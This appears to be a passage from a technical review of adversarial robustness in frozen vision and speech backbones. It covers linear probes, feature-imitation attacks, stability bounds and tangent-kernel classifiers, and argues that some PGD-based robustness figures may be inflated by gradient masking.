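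*Robustness through Cognitive Dissociation Mitigation in Contrastive Adversarial Training* (2022), mentioned earlier, reports the opposite result. A clean-trained head had 92.4% clean and 60.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, while an adversarially trained head on the same backbone had only 81.9% and 50.7%. The method, CLAF, uses class labels to group images for contrastive training, so its backbone is not self-supervised. During pretraining, it keeps retraining a linear classifier on the changing features and uses that classifier to generate the attacks.

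Surprisingly, the adversarially trained head is worse on both measures. The adversarial loss is convex in the head's weights, so well-run adversarial training should reach a loss on attacked training images at least as low as the clean-trained head's. Poor optimisation, overfitting, or the mismatch between loss and accuracy could explain the result.

The attack may also have been too weak against the clean-trained head. CLAF's evaluation used only PGD, which gave 18.3% robust accuracy for an ordinary supervised contrastive network, whereas Kim and colleagues measured 0.08% for the same method, architecture and budget. CLAF's clean-trained head still had 60.03% robust accuracy after 100 PGD steps, but more steps don't help if the softmax has saturated. Without a test under AutoAttack or the CW loss, CLAF's result is not good evidence that clean training gives the more robust head.

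#### New datasets and scarce labels

A backbone trained without labels might suit a new dataset better because it has not specialised in the old classes. RoCL, which is trained this way, transferred slightly better than Shafahi and colleagues' larger supervised network. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, it reached 73.93% clean and 18.62% robust accuracy, about 2 points and 1 point higher. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, it reached 45.84% and 15.33%, both about 4 points higher.

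Robust pretraining without labels helps much more when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues adversarially trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 using 1% of the labels and all the unlabelled images. Starting from the ACL backbone gave 75.66% clean and 50.67% robust accuracy, compared with 41.88% and 30.46% without pretraining. Even with all the labels and the whole network trainable, ordinary SimCLR pretraining raised robust accuracy only from 49.36% to 49.97%, whereas ACL raised it to 52.82%.

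### Does size help?

A larger backbone did not consistently help in the contrastive experiments. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 lowered SimCLR's robust accuracy from 0.63% to 0.07%. With RoCL, the same change raised the clean-trained head's score by 3.3 points and lowered the adversarially trained head's score by 2.4. CLIP's much larger training set did not help either.

Larger models are more accurate on images with ordinary damage such as noise or blur. *SynBench* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used clean CIFAR-10 images to train linear heads on three sizes of vision transformer, then tested them on corrupted images. Accuracy was 59.1% for the tiny model, 81.2% for the base model and 90.3% for the large one. But these corruptions are not chosen to fool the model, so the results are weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

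*SynBench* also includes a form of robust linear probing. It feeds a backbone random inputs from two artificial classes, each with a normal distribution. It assumes the resulting features are also normally distributed and calculates the best linear classifier when an attacker can move them by a distance ε. The score compares the margins in feature space with those possible on the raw inputs. With a required accuracy of at least 70%, the base model's score fell from 0.33 at ε = 0 to 0.06 at ε = 0.8, while the large model's fell from 0.26 to 0.11. The tiny model scored almost zero throughout.

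So the large model's score falls more slowly as ε grows. But the calculation perturbs only the features, so it doesn't measure how far an attack on the image can move them. Ko and colleagues used the scores to choose ε = 0.2 for training heads on CIFAR-10. Compared with ordinary heads, this raised the average of clean and corrupted accuracy by 1.0 point for the base model and 0.4 points for the large one.

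Neither larger size nor self-supervision replaced adversarial training of the backbone in any of these experiments. Self-supervision removed the need for labels during that training, and it may also allow one round of adversarial training to serve many later tasks.

### Making a speech backbone robust once

Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, tested this idea on three large pretrained speech models, Wav2Vec2, HuBERT and WavLM. They trained separate linear heads to recognise keywords, spoken commands, speakers and emotions. Each head took a weighted average of the backbone's layers as input, with the weights learned on clean audio. The attacker could add a perturbation 30 decibels below the signal, which limits its Euclidean length to about 3% of the signal's.

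On the original backbones, heads trained on clean audio had 67.5% to 97.0% clean accuracy but 0.5% to 7.5% robust accuracy. Mousavi and colleagues then adversarially trained each backbone on speech without task labels. They chose perturbations to move the layers' outputs as far as possible, giving the most weight to the layers that moved most. Training reduced this movement while keeping the outputs for clean audio close to those of the original model.

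Stabilising every layer matters because a future task may use any mixture of layers. The mixture's weights are non-negative and add up to one, so once the layers are rescaled to a common size, the mixed features cannot move further than the layer that moves most. Stabilising only the last layer does not guarantee that a mixture will be stable.

A second stage retrains only the head, still on clean audio, to increase the distance between the features and the decision boundaries. For Wav2Vec2, the averages over the four tasks were as follows, in per cent:

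| Backbone | Head | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Trained on clean audio | 86.1 | 2.4 |
| Last layer stabilised | Trained on clean audio | 83.2 | 24.9 |
| All layers stabilised | Trained on clean audio | 84.0 | 46.1 |
| All layers stabilised | Clean audio, larger margins | 82.9 | 50.4 |
| All layers stabilised | Trained on attacked audio | 80.9 | 53.1 |
| Adversarially trained for each task | Trained with the backbone | 81.6 | 63.0 |

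Most of the improvement comes from changing the backbone. Training the head on attacked audio adds 7 points to the clean-trained head's 46.1%, which is at the low end of the gains on image backbones. Increasing the margins on clean audio gives about 60% of that gain and loses less clean accuracy. Adversarial training for each task still gives 10 points more robustness than the best head on the shared backbone, but it requires a new training run each time.

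For these robust accuracies, an example counted as correct only if it withstood all four attacks, each with 50 steps and two restarts. On spoken commands, accuracy was 84.6% under the attack that moved the features furthest, 68.3% under one aimed at the nearest decision boundary, and 66.7% under all four together.

Low feature movement alone is not enough either. One variant of the first stage reduced movement by 93%, versus 82% for the chosen version, but lost 20.8 points of clean accuracy and gained only 13.5 points of robust accuracy. A network can reduce movement by shrinking all its features, but this also shrinks the differences between classes.

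Robust accuracy differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The Wav2Vec2 head with larger margins had 67.4% robust accuracy on keywords but only 29.6% on emotions. There are four emotion classes, so always predicting the most common one would score at least 25%. Even adversarially training the whole network on emotions reached only 38.7%.

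## Why does reweighting a standard network's last-layer features fail?

Retraining the head changes how much weight each feature gets, but the backbone alone determines how far and in which directions an attacker can move the features. If the attacker can move them almost anywhere, no choice of weights will help. Evidence suggests that this is the case for standard backbones, although no one has proved it for real image classifiers.

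### The condition a robust head must meet

Take an image x of class y, and let w_y be the row of W that gives the score for class y. The head prefers y to a rival class j when (w_y − w_j)·φ(x) is positive. An attack adds the displacement φ(x + δ) − φ(x) to the features. The head therefore stays correct under every allowed attack exactly when, for every rival class j,

(w_y − w_j)·φ(x) > max over allowed δ of (w_j − w_y)·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x))

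The left side is the clean margin, and the right side is the largest loss of margin that any displacement can cause. Scaling W scales both sides equally, so larger weights do not help. For each pair of classes, the head needs a direction along which the clean features are far apart and the displacements are short.

For two classes, this gives a test of the backbone itself. An attacker can produce one set of feature vectors from a given set of cat images and another from a given set of dog images. The convex hull of each set is the collection of all weighted averages of its points. A linear head with a constant term can be robust on all of these images exactly when the two hulls do not overlap.

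The hulls can overlap even if no attacked cat has the same features as a dog. Suppose attacks on one cat trace out a half-circle in feature space, and a dog's features lie inside the half-circle. A curved boundary could separate the two, but a flat one could not.

### When one image can imitate another

Even a non-linear head fails if an attack can exactly reproduce the features of an image from another class. Suppose a perturbation δ within the budget gives x + δ the same features as x′, an unmodified image of another class. Any head must then give x + δ and x′ the same label, so no head can be both correct on x′ and robust at x.

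If the attacker could give any image the same features as any image from another class, a head that classified even one cat image correctly under every attack would have to label every non-cat image a cat. With ten equally common classes, its clean and robust accuracy could then be at most 10%. A head that always gives the same answer already reaches 10%, so no head could be more robust.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, tested a similar situation on ImageNet photographs. They changed each colour value in a source image by at most 10/255 to bring the image's features as close as possible to those of an unrelated guide image. The attack didn't use class labels. On CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, they matched the 4,096 features of the last hidden layer. Across 100 random pairs, the network never gave the perturbed image the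 source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95 cases. Five other networks, including some trained to recognise places, gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

The perturbed images' features also landed among those of real images. On average, the distance between a perturbed image and its guide was 12% of the original distance between source and guide, or 32% with a budget of 5/255. In 71 of 100 pairs, the perturbed image had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide. Sabour and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to the features around each guide, and the perturbed images matched it about as well as the guide's real neighbours did.

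Attacks designed only to cause a wrong label are less thorough, but they also move the features far. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured distances in the last convolutional layer. Many adversarial images were further from real images of their original class than those images typically are from one another, and most were unusually close to the attacker's target class.

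The imitation attack worked less well on small images. With handwritten digits and some CIFAR-10 images, Sabour and colleagues had to allow larger changes, and traces of the guide became visible. This may be because small images have fewer values to change. CaffeNet's input has 154,587 colour values, about 38 for each feature in the last hidden layer, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The evidence for imitation is therefore strongest on large photographs, while many of the probe results come from CIFAR-10.

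#### What an approximate match still permits

The collision argument needs an exact match, and a distance of 12% is not exact. Let D be the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′), and suppose the attacker can bring x within a distance r of φ(x′). A linear head that is correct on x′ and on the attacked x must place its boundary between the two, so the boundary passes within r of φ(x′). If x′ can imitate x equally well, a head that is robust at both must also have its boundary within r of φ(x). Writing u for the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, this means

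|u · (φ(x′) − φ(x))| < 2r

With r = 0.12D, the boundary must be at an angle of less than 14° to the line between the two images. A head whose boundary is perpendicular to that line fails on at least one of the images.

Boundaries at such shallow angles can still work. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a head may separate two classes along a direction that accounts for only a small part of the distance between their images. A non-linear head has even more freedom because it can use any remaining difference, however small. Approximate imitation therefore makes a robust head much harder to find, but does not rule one out. However, the imitation attack does not use the head. An attacker who knows W only needs to cross the boundary, without reaching the guide's features, and the heads that Hua and colleagues trained on standard backbones failed against such attackers.

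#### Standard and robust features under the same attack

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) ran an imitation attack on standard and robust ResNet-50 networks. They measured how close a perturbation of limited Euclidean length could bring an image's penultimate features to those of a target image. A short perturbation brought the features close on the standard network, but on the robust network they stayed far from the target until the perturbation was much longer than those used in its training.

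Engstrom and colleagues then removed the limit on perturbation size. On the standard network, the perturbed image usually still looked like its source, even though its features nearly matched the target's. On the robust network, the image came to look like the target, so giving a cat image the features of a dog image requires visibly changing it. They did not train new heads on these features, but their comparison shows that adversarial training removes most of the ways a small perturbation can make one image's features match another's.

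### A bound from the stability of the features

Nern and colleagues prove that a linear head on stable features loses only a limited amount under attack. Let S be the average, over n test images, of the largest feature displacement that an attack within the budget can cause. Their first theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

adversarial loss − clean loss ≤ C₁ · L(W) · S + C₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

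Here C₁ limits how quickly the loss can change with the scores, C₂ is an upper limit on the loss, and L(W) measures the size of the head. For the cross-entropy loss, C₁ is 2 and L(W) is the length of the longest row of W.

The proof has three steps:

1. The cross-entropy loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any class score.
2. An attack changes the score of class j by w_j times the displacement, which is at most the length of w_j times the length of the displacement.
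3. Averaging over the test images gives the first term, and a standard inequality for averages of bounded quantities gives the second, which allows for the images being only a sample.

The theorem holds however the backbone and head were trained. It requires a bounded loss and a network that is fixed before the test images are drawn, so the training images cannot serve as test images. Cross-entropy is generally unbounded, so C₂ depends on how extreme the scores can become. With 10,000 images and ρ = 5%, the second term is about 0.014 times C₂.

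#### How tight the bound is

To test the first term, Nern and colleagues used the clean-trained heads described earlier, on robust backbones from CIFAR-100 (attacked at 8/255) and ImageNet (at 1/255). Multiplying out their measurements gives the following comparison:

| Backbone and new dataset | Displacement S | Longest row of W | Bound on the loss increase | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
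| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-100 to clothing | 2.11 | 4.6 | 19.4 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 to landscapes and buildings | 1.05 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 60 | 4.14 |
| ImageNet to clothing | 53.2 | 2.0 | 213 | 9.40 |
| ImageNet to landscapes and buildings | 2.75 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 0.14 |

The bound holds every time, but it is 12 to 55 times too large. In the first row, the clean loss is 0.82, so the bound allows a loss of 9.4 under attack. A head that ignores the image and gives all ten classes the same score has a loss of only 2.3, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the first row's head does better, although that head's measured robust accuracy is 42.2%. Most of the slack probably comes from the second step of the proof, which treats every displacement as if it pointed along a row of W.

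Their second theorem is the condition described earlier, that a prediction is safe if the displacement is shorter than the distance to the nearest class boundary. It follows from the exact margin condition by the same step, so it is loose for the same reason. With the ImageNet backbone, 56.2% of the landscape and building images met the second theorem's condition, while 85.3% withstood the attack. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.1% and 16%. Every image that met the condition also withstood the attack, but this check is not a certificate, because PGD may miss the largest displacement.

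#### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems show that stable features are sufficient for robustness, but not that they are necessary. In the earlier example of two brittle features with a robust sum, the displacements are long, but the right head cancels them. Nern and colleagues present their results as a proof of what others had observed about robustness transfer, including that non-robust representations lead to non-robust classifiers. The theorems support only the claim that robust representations lead to robust classifiers, and only when the classes are far enough apart.

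Their classification tests also use only robust backbones. They test a standard backbone in a smaller experiment, where networks estimate the position, size and orientation of simple shapes. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the average largest displacement was 2.29 for a robust backbone, 23.8 for a standard one and 29.25 for one with random weights. The loss increase, divided by the size of the head, ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 on the robust backbone and from 1.20 to 3.32 on the standard one.

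Another experiment suggests that clean training also makes the direction of the displacements more harmful. When Nern and colleagues fine-tuned the whole CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 images, the displacement rose from 0.98 to 8.93. The bound on the loss increase was then 23.4, which is 2.7 times the measured increase of 8.7, compared with 12 times for the linear probe. The ratio also fell on the other two datasets, to 3.7 and 2.7. After fine-tuning, the displacements apparently pointed more directly along the head's weights. But the head was trained together with the backbone, which could by itself have aligned the two. A head retrained afterwards might have used directions that the displacements affect less.

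### Neural collapse

One explanation for these failures is that a standard backbone gives the head very few directions to use. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this effect, called neural collapse, in 2020. If training continues after a network classifies all its training images correctly, the penultimate features of each class converge towards their mean. The class means become equally distant from one another, and the rows of W align with them. With ten classes, the differences between the means span only nine dimensions, even if φ(x) has hundreds of coordinates.

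Complete collapse would make reweighting almost pointless. With two classes, all features would lie on one line, and retraining the head could only move the threshold along that line. If attacks moved an image's features from one end of the line to the other, every threshold would fail.

This conclusion holds only if the attacked features also stay on the line, but neural collapse is an observation about unmodified training images. It can explain why a head has few alternatives, but it does not imply that an attack can move an image's features from one class mean to another. A robust network could collapse just as completely, with the features of each attacked image close to the mean of its own class, and a linear head would then be very robust.

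Even as an explanation for the lack of alternatives, it fits the probe results poorly:

- The standard ViT-B backbone of Hua and colleagues learned 1,000 ImageNet classes with 768 features. The means of 1,000 classes can span all 768 dimensions, so collapse need not remove any direction.
- If every image had one of ten feature vectors, a head could give at most ten different answers and could not exceed 10% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Shafahi and colleagues measured 49.66% with a standard CIFAR-10 backbone, so features of new images retain much more variety than this.
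- Contrastive backbones train without class labels and have no reason to collapse to class means, but linear heads on them fail under attack as well.

Neural collapse may still matter when the new head has the same task as the old one, because the new head then has little variety to learn from in the training images' features.

### Small mixtures that add up

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, propose an explanation for the displacements themselves. They study artificial images x = Mz + ξ, where the columns of M are d perpendicular patterns, z contains the strength of each pattern, and ξ is noise. Each image uses only about k of the d patterns. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths, in which all patterns matter about equally. The network that learns this task has one hidden layer, so its penultimate features are the outputs of its hidden neurons.

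They prove that after clean training, many neurons respond mainly to a single pattern, a useful and fairly robust feature. But each neuron also picks up a tiny weight on nearly every other pattern, because each gradient step adds a little of whatever correlates with the label on average. They call these small weights a dense mixture. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) restates the result with mixture weights of order k/d, but incorrectly describes k as the number of classes.

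#### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why such small weights matter. We set the theory's unspecified constants to 1 and leave out the noise and the neurons' thresholds. We take d = 1,000,000 and k = 144, and give each pattern in an image a strength of +1/12 or −1/12, so the image has length 1. The label is the sign of the sum of these strengths, and the sum is typically about 1 in size. Each neuron has weight 1 on its own pattern and k/d = 0.000144 on every other pattern.

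On a clean image, 144 neurons are active, and the mixtures change the total score by only about 2%. The attacker now adds all million patterns at once, each with strength 1/12,000 and a sign that works against the label. This perturbation has length 1/12. It changes a neuron's response to its own pattern by only 1/12,000, but the mixture adds up the whole perturbation:

1,000,000 × 0.000144 × 1/12,000 = 0.012

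Across 144 active neurons, the score moves by about 1.73, enough to reverse roughly nine out of ten labels. Without the mixtures, it would move by 0.012.

A new head cannot make this network robust. A neuron's weight in the head multiplies both its contribution to the label and its shift under attack, so reducing one also reduces the other. A head that uses only a quarter of the neurons has about 67% clean accuracy and 30% accuracy under this attack. No head gets above 50% under the attack, which is what always predicting the same class achieves when there are two classes. Removing the mixtures from the hidden weights would solve the problem, but a linear probe doesn't change those weights.

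#### What the theory proves

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that clean training leaves the network with almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data, so overfitting is not the cause. They also prove that adversarially training this network removes the mixtures and gives almost perfect robust accuracy on the artificial data. A linear classifier on the pixels or on the network's tangent features cannot reach that accuracy on the same data.

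These proofs do not cover a retrained head, because the output weights are fixed at 1. They also apply only to networks with one hidden layer and thresholds that follow a prescribed schedule. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* proves a similar divide in another artificial setting, where a transformer pretrained on clean data cannot reach optimal robustness on new tasks, even with unlimited pretraining tasks and clean examples.

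For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Allen-Zhu and Li first trained a ResNet-34 on clean CIFAR-10 images, reaching over 80% clean and 0% robust accuracy, and then trained it on attacked images, reaching over 65% clean and 42% robust accuracy. For most neurons, the weights before and after adversarial training had a correlation of roughly 0.8 or more, while their correlation with the initial random weights was only about 0.2 or less. This fits the idea that adversarial training mostly cleans up existing features, but it does not establish that dense mixtures made the deep network fragile.

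Neither class collapse nor mixtures accumulated in training can explain why untrained networks are also unstable. Sabour and colleagues repeated their imitation attack on CaffeNet with random weights. When they made the weights within each layer perpendicular to one another, the remaining distance at 10/255 was 12%, the same as in the trained network. With ordinary random weights it was 26%. The random network in Nern and colleagues' shape experiment also had larger displacements than the standard one. Part of the instability may come from the architecture, or from having many more pixels than features. In that case, clean training fails to remove an existing weakness and may also create mixtures.

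### Why last-layer retraining works against spurious correlations

Reweighting a standard network's features does solve a different robustness problem, reliance on spurious correlations. In one dataset that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a standard network relies partly on the background and often misclassifies waterbirds over land. They retrained only the linear head, on a small set of images in which each kind of bird appears equally often over each background. This greatly raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, to about the level of specialised methods that train the whole network.

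The margin condition explains this success. Replacing water with land also changes the features, perhaps by a lot, but mostly those that represent the background. The features that represent the bird stay roughly the same, so a head that gives the background features little weight loses little margin.

An attacker can also move the bird features. If a new head stops using the features that moved most, the attacker can change the perturbation to target the ones the head now uses. A change of background, by contrast, does not depend on the head, so a head that learns to ignore the background has solved the problem.

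A waterbird over land still has most of the features of a waterbird, so a retrained last layer has something reliable to use. After the attack of Sabour and colleagues, almost all of an image's features are those of a different image, the guide. The training data does not explain the difference in results, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained last layers on birds on unusual backgrounds, Hua and colleagues trained them on attacked images, and both sets of images showed which features were unreliable.

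## Does a standard network hold robust information outside its last layer?

A standard network may hold robust information outside its last layer, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that linear heads on penultimate features fail. In 2022 one group reported 76% robust accuracy using fixed features from a network trained only on clean images. They used the gradients of the network's scores with respect to all its weights as features, instead of φ(x). They attacked the classifier only with PGD, and there are good reasons to suspect that PGD overstates its robustness.

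To show that a standard network holds robust information it doesn't use, an experiment has to take features from a network trained on clean images and keep them fixed. It also has to attack the new classifier trained on those features, not the original network.

### Tangent features

Let f_c(x, θ) be a network's score for class c, where θ stands for all its weights. Changing the weights by a small amount Δ changes the score by approximately

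f_c(x, θ + Δ) − f_c(x, θ) ≈ Δ · ∇θ f_c(x, θ)

The gradient on the right has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the score rises as that weight grows. If θ is fixed, the gradient depends only on the image, so we can use it as a feature vector, whose entries are called tangent features. The right-hand side is then a linear classifier on these features with weights Δ.

The penultimate features are a small part of the tangent features. Since f_c(x) = w_c · φ(x), the gradient of the score with respect to w_c is φ(x), and its gradient with respect to the other rows of W is zero. A Δ that changes only the last layer therefore gives an ordinary linear head on φ(x). In a ResNet-18, φ(x) has 512 entries, while the gradient for all weights has roughly 11 million. The best classifier on the tangent features must be at least as robust as the best linear head and could be much more robust.

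Most of the other entries in the tangent features come from earlier layers. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for the weight between two units is the first unit's activation times the second unit's effect on the class score. A convolutional layer sums these products over positions in the image. Tangent features therefore contain the pixel values and the activations of every layer, multiplied by factors that depend on the image and the class. If an early layer holds robust information that later layers lose, a linear fit on tangent features might recover it.

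Such a fit is also far more flexible than a linear probe, with 11 million parameters compared with 5,120 for a ten-class head on 512 features. If it succeeded, that would show that a linear fit around the trained weights can produce robustness, which is a weaker claim than saying that the last layer failed to use it.

The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two images by the product of their tangent features:

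k(x, x′) = ∇θ f(x, θ) · ∇θ f(x′, θ)

Theorists often study infinitely wide networks, whose kernel doesn't change during training. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) analyses two-layer networks under this kind of approximation and finds that a classifier can fit noisy training data, predict clean test data well and still be vulnerable to attack. In practical networks, the tangent features change during training, so results for the initial kernel don't establish what a trained network's tangent features contain. *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks* (LeJeune and Alemohammad, 2023) models this change by letting the features transform while the linear model trains on them.

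### A linear fit on a trained network's tangent features

Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, tested this directly. Their procedure was:

1. Train a ResNet-18 for up to 100 epochs, on either clean or attacked images.
2. Freeze its weights and its batch normalisation statistics, which fixes the tangent features.
3. Discard the network's own output, so that the new classifier starts with a score of zero for every class.
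4. Train the linear weights Δ for another 100 epochs.
5. Attack the new classifier with PGD, using a budget of 4/255 in the main experiments.

Storing the features would be impractical. Each image has 11 million numbers for each of ten classes, which take up about 450 megabytes, so the CIFAR-10 training set would need more than 20 terabytes. The researchers instead computed the product of Δ and the gradient directly, so this stage took about twice as much compute as ordinary training.

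The CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Source of the tangent features | Δ trained on clean images, clean / PGD | Δ trained on attacked images, clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 34.11 / 0.00 | 10.46 / 6.27 |
| Network trained on clean images | 85.06 / 41.41 | 84.85 / 76.15 |
| Network trained on attacked images | 79.65 / 55.46 | 81.23 / 57.50 |

For comparison, ordinary adversarial training of the whole network gave 81.58% clean and 51.77% robust accuracy.

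The clean-trained Δ in the middle row is already surprising. The classifier has 41.41% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, although neither the network nor the linear fit was trained on attacked images. The original network has practically none. The CIFAR-10 result varies by ±9.75 points over three runs, compared with ±0.75 for clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the same procedure gave 14.16% robust accuracy, with a spread of only ±1.03 points.

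Gaining robustness requires discarding the network's original output. When Loo and colleagues kept that output and added the linear fit to it, a network trained on clean images gained little or no robustness. By about epoch 30, the original output already fits the training images, so the added term stays small and the attacker can still exploit the original output.

They explain the result by the order in which the network learns. Its final output is roughly the sum of the changes made throughout training, each of which depends on the tangent features at that moment. These features are brittle early in training, when most of the final output is formed. The robustness available from them then rises, but by the time it peaks, the network has almost nothing left to fit. If this account is right, a standard network ends up with robust features that it learned too late to use.

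Two other observations in the paper are compatible with this account. When the researchers switched a network from clean to attacked images after 50 epochs, its kernel changed much less than it had at the start of training. So a standard network's kernel seems closer to a robust network's than to an untrained one's, much as Allen-Zhu and Li found for the weights. The researchers also generated images that aligned most closely with each kernel's leading directions. These images looked like noise for the untrained network, showed some object edges for the standard network, and clearly belonged to different classes for the robust network. But even if a network's kernel resembles a robust one, small perturbations can still move the network's features a long way.

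### Is the 76% figure reliable?

In their abstract, Loo and colleagues report 76.1% robust accuracy for "adversarial training on top of a fixed kernel". They don't say there where the kernel comes from, but the table shows that it comes from the network trained on clean images. If the figure is correct, it is the best evidence of unused robust information in a standard network. An adversarially trained head on the penultimate features has almost no robustness, while the same kind of training on all the tangent features would keep nine tenths of the clean accuracy under attack.

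Convexity helps make such a result possible, because the score is linear in Δ and the adversarial loss is therefore convex in Δ, as it is for a linear head. Loo and colleagues say they have no clear explanation, but they offer two conjectures. The first, similar to this one, is that changing only linear weights in the second stage may avoid some of the instability of adversarial training. The second is that clean training first learns the global structure of the task, and adversarial training then fits the local structure.

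The comparison with ordinary adversarial training exaggerates the advantage because the baseline is weak. At 8/255, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in this paper had 35.80% robust accuracy, while Kim and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 44.50%, though the attacks may differ in strength. Loo and colleagues did not search for the best training settings, and they observed robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy peaks and then falls during training. A better baseline would reduce the advantage, but probably not eliminate the 24-point gap at 4/255.

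The untrained network has as many tangent features as the trained one, but an adversarially trained fit on them does no better than giving the same answer every time. So the number of features alone does not produce the 76%. A clean fit on the same features reaches only 34% clean accuracy after 100 epochs, which suggests that they are hard to train on for any purpose. This control therefore shows that clean training makes the features more useful, but it does not show whether they hold more robust information or are just easier to train on.

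It is also odd that the standard network's tangent features do so much better than the robust network's, at 76.15% compared with 57.50%, because with penultimate features the robust network does much better. This could be a real property of tangent features, or PGD may be particularly weak against one of the two classifiers.

#### How PGD can miss an attack on tangent features

A classifier on tangent features can mask its gradients even when the network that supplied them does not. Residual networks normally use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Suppose one unit computes max(0, x − 0.5) from a pixel value x between 0 and 1 and passes the result directly to the score. Its output changes continuously with x. But one of the tangent features is the gradient of the score with respect to the unit's additive constant, here −0.5. This feature is 0 when x is below 0.5 and 1 when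 x is above it, so it jumps at 0.5.

The gradient with respect to the last layer's bias is always 1, so the linear fit can also use a constant feature. With a weight of 2 on the jumping feature and −1 on the constant one, the score is +1 above 0.5 and −1 below.

If an image has x = 0.51 and the true label +1, a budget of 4/255, about 0.016, is enough to move x below 0.5 and reverse the prediction. But the score is flat on both sides of the jump, so its gradient with respect to x is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. It finds the attack only if a random starting point falls below 0.5.

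A deep network has many such units, and its scores also slope between the jumps, so PGD has a nonzero gradient to use there. That gradient still doesn't account for the jumps themselves, and nobody seems to have measured how much this matters for a ResNet-18. Linear heads on φ(x) avoid the problem because the features of a ReLU network are continuous functions of the input image.

Adversarial training could make the error larger. It selects any classifier that withstands the attack used during training, including one that separates the classes at jumps that PGD cannot detect. This objection applies more to the 76.15% than to the 41.41%, because training on clean images doesn't select classifiers for resistance to PGD.

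#### Signs of masking in the published results

Loo and colleagues repeated their experiments at 8/255 and report that the main findings hold. The clean-trained fit on the standard network's features had 32.29% robust accuracy, with a spread of ±8.36. This fit doesn't depend on the attack budget, so the results at both budgets describe the same kind of classifier. Its accuracy falls 44 points, from 85.06% without an attack to 41.41% at 4/255, and only another 9 points at 8/255.

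When the budget doubled, this classifier lost 22% of its robust accuracy, which is unusually little for one that never trained on attacked images. The defended network that passed the five masking checks lost about 40% when the budget doubled from 8/255, and Hua and colleagues' linear head on Stanford Dogs lost 58% when it doubled from 4/255. One would expect a smaller loss if PGD fails on some images regardless of the budget. The runs vary so much that the real loss could be quite different, so the result only hints at such failures.

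A control experiment points the same way. The researchers took a network after 10 epochs of adversarial training and trained a new classifier on clean images in two ways. One was the linear fit on fixed tangent features. The other updated the network's weights normally with a very low learning rate, and used the difference between the new and the old output as the score. The results were:

| Second stage | Clean | PGD | Change in the kernel |
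|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, fixed tangent features | 81.73 | 62.09 | 0 |
| Ordinary updates, learning rate 0.0001 | 82.11 | 44.99 | 0.014 |
| Ordinary updates, learning rate 0.01 | 82.21 | 44.39 | 0.029 |

The last column is 0 for identical kernels and 1 for kernels with nothing in common. Loo and colleagues conclude that the features must stay fixed to keep their full robustness. But masking could also produce a 17-point loss from such a small change in the kernel. When the weights change by a small but finite amount, each jump becomes a steep slope that PGD can follow. If masking is the cause, the first row would look more robust only because it is harder to attack with gradients.

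The transfer results are ambiguous in the same way. Perturbations computed against the linear fits were much less effective on the original networks than perturbations computed against ordinary networks. The researchers take this as a sign that the linear fits and the original networks use different features, but perturbations from a failing attack would also transfer poorly.

Loo and colleagues list their use of PGD as a limitation, calling it "unproven" against classifiers of this kind. No later work appears to have tested the 76% figure with AutoAttack. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) discusses their paper and follows the kernel over 200 epochs instead of 100, but it also measures robustness with PGD, using 20 steps.

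AutoAttack would be a better test because part of it needs no gradients, but even it might not be enough. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* cites earlier findings that AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy for several models. It also cites work in which training with differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model reveals about individual training examples, made an ordinary convolutional network more resistant to PGD. A training procedure can therefore interfere with gradient attacks even when the network has no unusual layers. A more specific test would make a copy of the classifier with each jump replaced by a smooth slope, compute perturbations on the copy, and apply them to the original, much as Zhang and colleagues replaced a ranking rule with an average.

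Until someone runs such a test, the 41% and 76% figures are best read as upper estimates of these classifiers' robustness. Much lower figures would still be important, since even 30% would far exceed any robustness measured for a linear head on a standard backbone's penultimate features.

### Robust and brittle directions in the kernel

A kernel also offers a way to find out which parts of a prediction are robust. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, split the prediction of an infinitely wide network into separate features. Let X be the training images, Y their labels, and Θ(X, X) the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training images. If this matrix has eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i, the fully trained network predicts

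f(x) = Σ f⁽ⁱ⁾(x), where f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = λ_i⁻¹ · Θ(x, X)ᵀ v_i v_iᵀ Y

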